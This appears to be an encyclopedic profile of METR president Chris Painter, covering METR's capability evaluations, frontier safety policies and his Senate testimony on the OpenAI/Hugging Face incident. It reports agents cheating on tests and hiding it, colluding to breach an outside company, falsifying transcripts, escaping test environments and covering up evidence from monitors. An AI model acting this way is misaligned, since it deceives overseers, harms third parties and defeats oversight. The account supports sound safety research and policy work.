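# Chris Painter of METR: Career and Public Work on AI Safety Policy

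## From machine learning in medicine to president of METR

Chris Painter is the president of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI systems for the ability to cause severe harm. He was its policy director until early 2026. Most of his public record comes from helping AI companies write frontier safety policies and explaining METR's findings to journalists and lawmakers. In these policies, companies promise certain safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. His most prominent explanation of METR's findings was written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. He is not Christopher Painter, the former US cyber diplomat.

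### What METR tests

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The organisation says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it, and it publishes its results so that governments, companies and the public can act on them. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, put its staff at 30 people in April 2026.

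METR mostly studies AI agents. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent gets a task and some tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run code, and keeps choosing its next step until it finishes or gets stuck. An agent uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot, with ordinary software that runs the model in a loop.

ARC Evals, as METR called itself until December 2023, described on its old homepage how it tested such an agent. The researchers explained to the model what tools it had and gave it a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server. The model then wrote out an action. If the action was safe and legal, the researchers carried it out and sent back the output, and the model chose its next action. If the action could cause real-world harm, they simulated the result. For example, when the model sent an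 email, a researcher received it and replied as the recipient. The researchers also watched where the model got stuck and made small changes to its instructions to see whether those were enough to get it through.

This is an example of a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, not whether it would. The small fixes matter because a model's failure is only reassuring if the testers made a real effort to get it to succeed. ARC Evals first studied what it called autonomous replication, in which an AI keeps itself running on a cloud server, obtains money and computing power, and uses them to make more copies of itself. A model that cannot manage even the basic steps is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and this argument is fairly simple to check. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps, but ARC Evals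 warned that its tests were not yet robust, partly because it had not fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to remove some of their weaknesses.

An argument of that kind holds only as long as the models keep failing, so it helps to know how fast they are improving. METR tries to measure this with its best-known work, the time-horizon chart. It hired expert software developers to do a set of programming and AI research tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The chart plots the length of task that agents can complete, measured by how long the human experts took. That length doubled about every seven months over several years, and by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months. When Painter and his colleague Joel Becker appeared on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots that month, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a score of nearly 12 hours, meaning that it could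 complete tasks that take a person that long, regardless of how much time the model itself needs.

TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026) points out that the chart also covers only software tasks and counts a task length as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time, which would be far too unreliable for many real jobs. The Star quotes a much harsher verdict from the AI researcher Nathan Witkin, who called the method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless." METR itself has published evidence that points in the opposite direction from the chart. In a randomised trial in 2025, developers with AI coding tools were 19% slower, although they believed they were about 20% faster. METR later estimated that the tools were probably by then speeding developers up by about 20%.

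By 2026 agents were so capable that METR could no longer judge their risk from capability tests alone, so it now also examines whether agents would attempt harmful actions and whether their developers would catch them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check. In one test the agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did markedly worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement or stealth. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission,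 but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

Nobody outside a company can do this sort of work without the company's agreement. Managing METR's relationships with these companies is a large part of Painter's job.

### Biotechnology, the Pentagon and a debate experiment

According to METR's two-sentence staff biography, Chris Painter began by applying machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to medicine and biotechnology. METR doesn't name an employer or give dates. He then became a Technology and National Security Fellow at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the US Defense Department set up in 2018 to bring AI into use across the armed forces. The department merged the centre into a new digital and AI office in 2022, so the fellowship must have fallen between those years.

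The same summary appears almost word for word in *Chris Painter*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so that version is not independent confirmation. Alongside his job at METR, Painter is an adjunct senior fellow in the Technology and National Security Program at CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. CNAS gives no start date for the fellowship.

Both biographies omit an earlier link between Painter and AI safety. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran experiments on an idea called AI safety via debate. Two experts argue in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a worse one. If the honest expert reliably wins, developers could use the same kind of contest to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves.

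*Writeup*, the report on the project by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes using people as stand-ins for the AI debaters. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The first debates were free-form and did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions, feign confusion and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. When the team made each round focus on a single disputed claim, dishonest debaters instead used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. Cross-examination seemed to help with that. A debater could question several copies of the opponent (in practice,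 teammates) who were not allowed to confer, then show the judge where their answers disagreed. The team had not yet solved the problem of an argument so large that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it.

The main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. Their acknowledgements thank the contractors who took part in the experiments and name four of them, including a Chris Painter. They give no biographical details, but he is probably the same person, since Barnes went on to found the organisation that Painter now helps to run. The acknowledgement identifies him as a paid participant in the experiments, not as an OpenAI researcher. It also suggests that he and Barnes had worked on the same project years before METR existed, though it doesn't show that this led to his being hired there.

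### From ARC Evals to METR

At the AI company DeepMind, Barnes had worked with the chief scientist on forecasting AI progress. At OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she helped develop safety targets and tested models before release for misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend. She left in 2022 and started the evaluation project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded.

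Christiano came from OpenAI too. He had run its language model alignment team and, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, led the research behind an influential paper on training AI systems from human preferences. He hosted and advised ARC Evals, which Barnes ran with a small team of employees and contractors kept largely separate from the rest of ARC. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also advised her. ARC Evals' first partners were Anthropic and OpenAI.

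The old ARC Evals homepage already contains the idea that Painter later spent much of his time on. If a model passed the threshold for autonomous replication, its developer might have to meet standards for protecting it from theft, monitoring what it does and making sure it behaves as intended. ARC Evals had not decided whether it would set such standards.

The separation from ARC took a few months, according to the dates in *Updates*, METR's list of its announcements. On 19 September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC and become its own organisation. A week later it published its case for Responsible Scaling Policies, the first name for frontier safety policies. On 4 December it took the name METR. Accounts of its founding therefore differ. TIME dates it from Barnes's departure from OpenAI in 2022, and the New York Times from the spin-out in 2023.

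Emma Abele built much of the new organisation. According to METR's *Emma Abele*, she joined in March 2023 as chief of staff and gradually took over more of managing the team while working closely with Barnes on strategy. On 26 April 2024 METR announced that Abele was moving from president to executive director and Barnes was becoming head of research. Abele has been on leave since February 2025, according to a later version of *Emma Abele*, but still advises METR and sits on its board. By April 2026 Barnes was chief executive.

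Christiano served on METR's board and advised it, but no longer has a role there. He is now executive director of ARC and a technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, where he was previously technical lead.

### Policy director, then president

No reliable public source reports when Painter joined, where or what he studied, or how he explains his move from biotechnology into AI policy. The Pentagon fellowship may have helped him make that move, but this is a guess based on the order of his jobs.

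Painter succeeded Abele as president of METR between late February and 17 April 2026. TIME magazine still called him director of policy in late February. On 17 April, The American Compass Podcast's *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter* (2026) introduced him as president, and a New York Times profile published that day used the same title. METR's list of announcements has no entry for the change, although it has one for the 2024 reshuffle.

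As president, Painter leads METR's dealings with governments and AI companies. According to METR, he is also working to expand its third-party risk assessment, in which an outside organisation examines a company's AI risks. Barnes oversees the technical team that designs and runs the evaluations, while Painter's job is broadly to get companies and governments to use the results. Their roles overlap, because a risk assessment requires a company's confidential information as well as good tests, and anyone negotiating over safeguards has to understand what the tests can and cannot establish.

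METR's other policy staff also work across that line. Michael Chen, for example, helps AI developers design their safety policies and comments on proposed public policy. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he has also assisted with outside evaluations, including a review of one developer's report on the risk of sabotage by AI agents. He contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended, and has dealt with US government bodies on how to evaluate advanced AI.

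## Helping companies write commitments that trigger safeguards

METR evaluates what AI models can do, and Painter's policy team worked out what companies should do with the results. He described the job that way in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk that the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published in February 2025. He said one common answer is that companies should use the results to decide when to tighten their security. An if-then commitment is a promise to do so when a model reaches a set level of capability.

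### The five steps, and a real example

In one of Painter's examples, the threat is that an untrained person makes a biological weapon. The company sets a capability threshold, such as a model being able to guide that person through the work, and chooses a test that would show when a model gets close. Then it names the safeguards. The model must refuse such requests, and security must be good enough that nobody can steal its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and train the refusals away. Finally, the company states what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready, which in the design Painter described is to stop developing more capable models until they are.

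That last step has caused the most trouble. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds is for AI that can do AI research, and one of the main safeguards is protecting the model's weights from theft.

1. Threat: AI that automates research could speed up progress so much that other dangers, such as new weapons, develop very quickly. Anyone who stole the weights could put the same abilities to harmful use.
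2. Threshold: Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Alternatively, AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.
3. Test: there is no fixed exam. For the second version of the threshold, Anthropic compares the progress it sees or expects with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so a doubled year would bring growth of about 81 times (9 × 9).
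4. Safeguard: the developer should make a strong argument that even attackers with the backing of a top-tier state won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing the model. Anthropic thinks this would take roughly level 4 security on a scale from the think tank RAND. Level 3 should deter criminal hackers, and the levels above it are aimed at states.
5. If the safeguard isn't ready: Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. One is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is that it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

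Outside those two situations, Anthropic may go ahead. It recommends the safeguard in step 4 for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own, more modest plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development work, use AI to search them for threats, and publish what it finds. The condition that triggers the safeguard is therefore fairly precise, but Anthropic only partly commits to the response.

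Even the condition that triggers safeguards has been hard to write. Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July 2026. The July revision addressed the case where AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles slow it down by the same amount. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the overall pace of progress might not change.

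### From METR's proposal to a common format

Anthropic adopted the first version of its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, made the general case for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and thanked it for help with the commitments, particularly on testing whether models can act autonomously.

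Under the proposal, a developer says what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up its models without better protections. ARC Evals wanted policies that reliably prevented dangerous situations without delaying development when it was safe. It also asked how outsiders could check that a company was following its policy, and how to stop the company from changing it hastily or in secret.

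Painter said that METR first made the request to companies in this form in early 2023, with advice from Christiano and others, and that it had since directly helped many companies write their policies. METR published the proposal and its later reviews under its own name, so it is unclear how much of them Painter wrote.

The format spread quickly after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies began signing a pledge to publish policies of this kind. By the time of Painter's talk, up to 20 companies had signed. METR compared the early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it first published in August 2024 and updated that November and again on 9 December 2025.

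A later version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine shared elements, including outside oversight and a process for updating the policy. It also shows how much the companies differ. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, not only catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores. METR also keeps an index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which at one point named six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul pledge but had not published a policy. METR says that inclusion in the index isn't an endorsement.

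Painter called the result a "pseudo-standard" for comparing the plans of very different companies. That seems fair, although comparing the plans can't establish whether the companies follow them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the format also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Why Painter favours conditional red lines

People arguing about AI risk often get stuck on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Painter likes red lines because they let people agree on a plan without settling that question. Someone who thinks the danger is far off or imaginary should have little objection to safeguards that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because if they are right, the company won't have to use them.

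These commitments cost a company something even if the danger never comes. The company has to pay for the tests in any case, and strong security takes so long to build that work must start well before a model reaches the threshold. This still costs much less than stopping now, and people who disagree about the future could plausibly agree to it.

Painter also argues that these commitments can change office politics. Executives tend to see model development as essential, and security and safety as nice to have. Once a company has promised better security for its next model, the security team could hold up the product. He said he had seen this lead companies to hire more people and spend more on protection than he thinks they otherwise would have.

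Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea and later joined Anthropic, has given a similar account of the policy's effects there. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) on certain weapons-related topics much better than they would have without the policy. That required many teams to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He was less sure about its effect on security. It brought more staff and effort, but much of the effort went into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, perhaps in place of more ordinary improvements. Both men helped promote these policies, so neither is a neutral source, but Karnofsky's mixed verdict on security makes his praise for the jailbreak work easier to believe.

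### Where the promises become difficult

Most of the difficulties Painter described in the talk involved cost or evidence. Some companies at the frontier of AI research had fewer than 30 employees. Someone told him that meeting the security requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the whole team onto security. Painter, who said he was not a security expert, asked the security researchers in the audience to make strong protection cheaper for small companies. Even with enough money, a company may not be able to keep out a determined state. Painter noted that people disagree about whether it can, and for how long.

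Companies also asked him whether the tests measured added danger, since a model that explains something about biological weapons may be no more useful than a web search. They also wanted to know exactly which tests could stand in for each threshold before agreeing to stop work based on the results.

Painter worried that too few outside experts were checking the tests. His colleague Luca Righetti had examined OpenAI's tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. In Painter's view, companies too easily blur the claim that they explored what a model could do with the claim that they found the limit of its abilities by giving it harder and harder tasks until it failed. Only the second claim supports the argument companies were relying on at the time, that their models weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous.

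That argument was already getting harder to make. METR's RE-Bench study used AI research tasks designed to take a human expert eight hours. Models did about as well as the experts had done in their first two hours. Painter expected AI to master even eight-hour tasks soon, which would leave testers with no tasks that models reliably failed. He suggested watching other signals, such as incident reports and how much AI companies use AI in their own research. Companies would also have to show that they could control a dangerous model, for example by monitoring what it does.

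Early policies focused on autonomous replication, but by 2025 Painter had become more worried about AI that automates AI research, because nobody could confidently predict how fast such a system's other abilities would grow. He said companies rarely asked why this threshold mattered. Those already worried about weapons could see that a self-improving system might soon be able to help build them.

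Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reflects the shift he predicted. It argues partly that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and partly that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models misbehaved.

### What a company can't promise alone

A company can promise to test its models, spend money on security and hold back its own products, but it can't promise that the public will be safe, because a competitor may build the same dangerous model without the safeguards. It also may not be able to promise to keep the strongest states out of its systems. RAND judged that the highest security level it defined wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

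The original proposal had an escape clause for the first problem. Painter explained that a company could cross its own red line if it decided that AI had already made the world intolerably dangerous and that standing still would make things worse. But it would have to tell the authorities, call for state intervention, and make clear to its staff and the public that the danger was real and immediate. He wanted companies to spell out these duties, including what would count as calling for intervention and how much they would have to tell the public.

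Painter thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to cross their red lines because others were doing so. He especially didn't want companies to pretend they still had the risk under control. If several openly said they wished they could keep to their limits but couldn't do it alone, governments might know how to solve the problem. He therefore welcomed a new Google policy which, as he remembered it, made Google's commitments depend on others doing the same.

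He was much vaguer about what governments should then do. He mentioned legislation or emergency action but said he was agnostic about the form. When a UK government representative asked what would be realistic, Painter, who didn't want voluntary promises to limit what the law could require, replied that governments should reach their own answer and could be tougher on companies than companies were on themselves.

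This plan depends on a company being able to show convincingly that the danger has arrived. Karnofsky now thinks that point may never come. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years unable to show that its model is safe or to persuade a government that it is dangerous. This is a serious problem for the escape clause, and Painter's talk doesn't solve it.

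### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy was much closer to the original design. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The policy allowed some flexibility, though. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't introduce one set of required safeguards immediately, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

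Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Painter had reviewed an early draft of the new version. In TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he called the change understandable but a bad sign for society's readiness for the risks of AI.

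His verdict fits what he had said a year earlier, that he expected competition to put pressure on the red lines and wanted companies to admit it when this happened. Anthropic did admit it. It said that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, though it added that this situation hadn't yet arisen. It also published the protections it thought the whole industry needed. Painter had hoped that a company crossing a red line would sound an alarm, but Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to cross one.

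Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and defends it with more enthusiasm than Painter. He says the policies had three purposes: to push companies to build protections, to try out practices that could later become law, and to create agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a central goal. He also thought the old policy had begun to do harm. It seemed to require protection against state attackers at capability levels that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff could respond with long-shot projects or hope that the deadline wouldn't come, and they would have a strong incentive to conclude that each new model was still below the threshold.

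Critics had understood the pledge very differently. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding precommitment. Another said that people had made career decisions because they believed Anthropic would stop if the danger became too great. Their reading was understandable. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published a defence of the policies, *RSPs are pauses done right*, which described them as allowing companies to scale up their models only if evaluation results permitted it.

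Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the original METR proposal included the escape clause. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He is right about the policy's terms, but the critics are more convincing about what the promise meant. If a company can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes burdensome, it gives outsiders little protection. The escape clause would at least have required the company to announce an immediate danger before going ahead.

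They also disagree about whether a pause would help. Karnofsky thinks some competitors would use one to catch up, and that an early alarm could make Anthropic look foolish. His critics answer that if even the most safety-minded company won't insist on showing that its models are safe, nobody else will feel obliged to. Neither side can prove its case, because no leading company has tried a long pause on its own.

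### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's firmest remaining promises are about disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating the same risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also get an outside review if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

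As a result, evaluators like METR now check the company's reasoning as well as helping to write its promises. In 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, though it doesn't treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met that goal in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks.

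Anthropic has also slowed down in ways the policy didn't clearly require. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

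These decisions support Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without a rigid promise. They don't resolve the critics' objections, since Anthropic chose the delays itself and can end them when it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he wants AI development to slow down and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but he still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

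## Reporting evaluators' findings to the public and the Senate

Painter also tells people outside the AI companies what evaluators have found inside them. He discussed these findings on several podcasts in 2026 and testified about them under oath before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In April he was explaining how to measure what AI agents can do, and by August he was describing what some of them had done without permission.

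### Explaining the tests on podcasts

In April, Painter appeared on The American Compass Podcast, a policy show for American conservatives. According to the episode's description, he and the host, Oren Cass, discussed the time horizon as a measure of how independently an AI agent can work, the difficulty of testing for alignment and sabotage, and constraints from computing power and organisational bottlenecks. They also discussed what happens when AI systems contribute more to their own development and people can no longer measure their abilities.

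An agent with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours. It will usually do better on ten-minute tasks and worse on tasks that take a full day. A single scale makes it easy to compare models. METR found, for example, that mid-2025 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had about the same autonomous abilities as the leading models of late 2024.

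Testing for alignment or sabotage means finding out what an agent would do, which can't be measured in hours, so METR instead rates incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted, for example by using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent that openly ignored a limit would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness.

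Painter went on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, after another report of agents going rogue. According to CNAS's *The White House's Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026), dated 7 August, he discussed how to get these models under control. METR was then investigating the most serious case, and its investigators had finished their second visit to OpenAI's offices the day before.

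METR's plan for handling such cases had already come out in late July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would ask whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause, for example by removing part of the training data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

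To do all this, investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner.

### What Painter told the Senate

The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Painter as the first witness at the hearing, which took place in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The hearing's central example was the incident at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models, data and code. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models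 compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. Hugging Face dated the attack to 11 July, and OpenAI announced ten days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised this.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures Painter gave for the test. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those 1,200 went on to take part in the breach.

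The first figure is uncertain. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published a month before the hearing, reported that OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents. Painter may have been counting only some of the runs. The other three figures match the paper's.

Painter said the agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. He described the Hugging Face breach as "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal." METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could pass without getting caught cheating, whereas early accounts said they broke in to steal the answers. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, which the test included by mistake. Agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside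 their assignment, but joined in anyway.

Painter's account of the motive makes the incident more worrying. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI might have solved much of the problem by protecting the answers better, but that would do little to stop hundreds of agents from working together for days to deceive whoever checks their work.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) also discussed patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. He told the senators that, with concern about AI rising, policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems.

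The evidence shows a pattern that extends beyond OpenAI. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, some made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done. According to CNAS, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. These incidents don't establish how often agents misbehave. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that METR did not think current agents could take over directly.

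Painter called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the most advanced models can do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If outsiders know what a model can do, they can prepare before something goes wrong. Incident reports let other companies and potential targets learn from a failure. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents. The newsletter Platformer points out that even in this case, OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail.

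However, a company can only disclose what it notices. At least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had carried out the hack. A week after the hearing, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe their agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Without that protection, a duty to report might mostly reveal misbehaviour by agents that are worse at hiding it.

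The government moved some way towards Painter's position in October. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, then told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. It also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Anthropic's disclosure seems more likely than Painter's testimony to have prompted these steps.

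### Liability, embedded evaluators and China

The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was more interested in who should pay for the damage, and his rule was "if you break it, you pay for it." According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he planned a bill that would make AI companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users that deploy an agent to commit crimes.

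Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offers some ways to hold companies accountable, such as state negligence claims and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law fits less well, because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Ohm therefore recommended strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that the developer pays even if it was not careless. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue under the main federal hacking law.

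Hawley's and Ohm's proposals would work better with the disclosure Painter wants, since anyone suing over a breach needs to know what the agents did. But the proposals could also make disclosure harder to get, because a company that expects its incident report to be used in court has a reason to write a vague one or to keep outside investigators away. OpenAI already had reason to worry about this, since a legal advocacy group had sued it over the Hugging Face incident the day before the hearing. The group sought an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

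Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people in pursuit of other goals. He wanted Congress to require embedded evaluations, in which qualified independent researchers get the same access as employees and test for alignment throughout development. He said that models are getting better at recognising safety tests and could hide their intentions during them. This would make a single test of a finished model much less reassuring. Embedded researchers could also catch problems that disclosure rules don't bring to light because a company missed them or would rather not report them.

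Hobbhahn also wanted companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. When Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully understand. Unreadable reasoning would make investigations like METR's much harder, because METR relied on the agents' reasoning to work out why they acted as they did.

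Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, took a position closer to Painter's. He wanted companies to give third parties their incident logs and figures on how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research. Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos also asked for better information-sharing, mainly for utility operators. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that tried thousands of passwords and failed because the utility had changed the defaults.

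Several senators worried that safeguards would let China get ahead. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, also insisted that the United States had to stay competitive. Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Kokotajlo argued that if American developers were required to put less effort into making AI improve itself, Chinese progress would slow too.

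Ernst's objection is a serious argument against a pause, but it barely applies to incident reports, which take little time away from research. It applies more to publishing details of what models can do and how companies build them, since rivals could use some of that information. Painter's call for disclosure therefore needs to distinguish facts the public needs from facts that mainly help competitors. Companies currently decide much of this themselves.

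### What the investigators could see

Painter was presenting the work of his METR colleagues Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice as they raised questions about the data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, all with the agents' raw reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

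To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main period, so Painter's figures for the board have fairly good support.

The explanation of why the agents behaved as they did is less certain. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The investigators expect that other mistakes remain. In at least 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. METR found no sign of larger falsifications, but acknowledged that a good enough cover-up might leave no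 trace.

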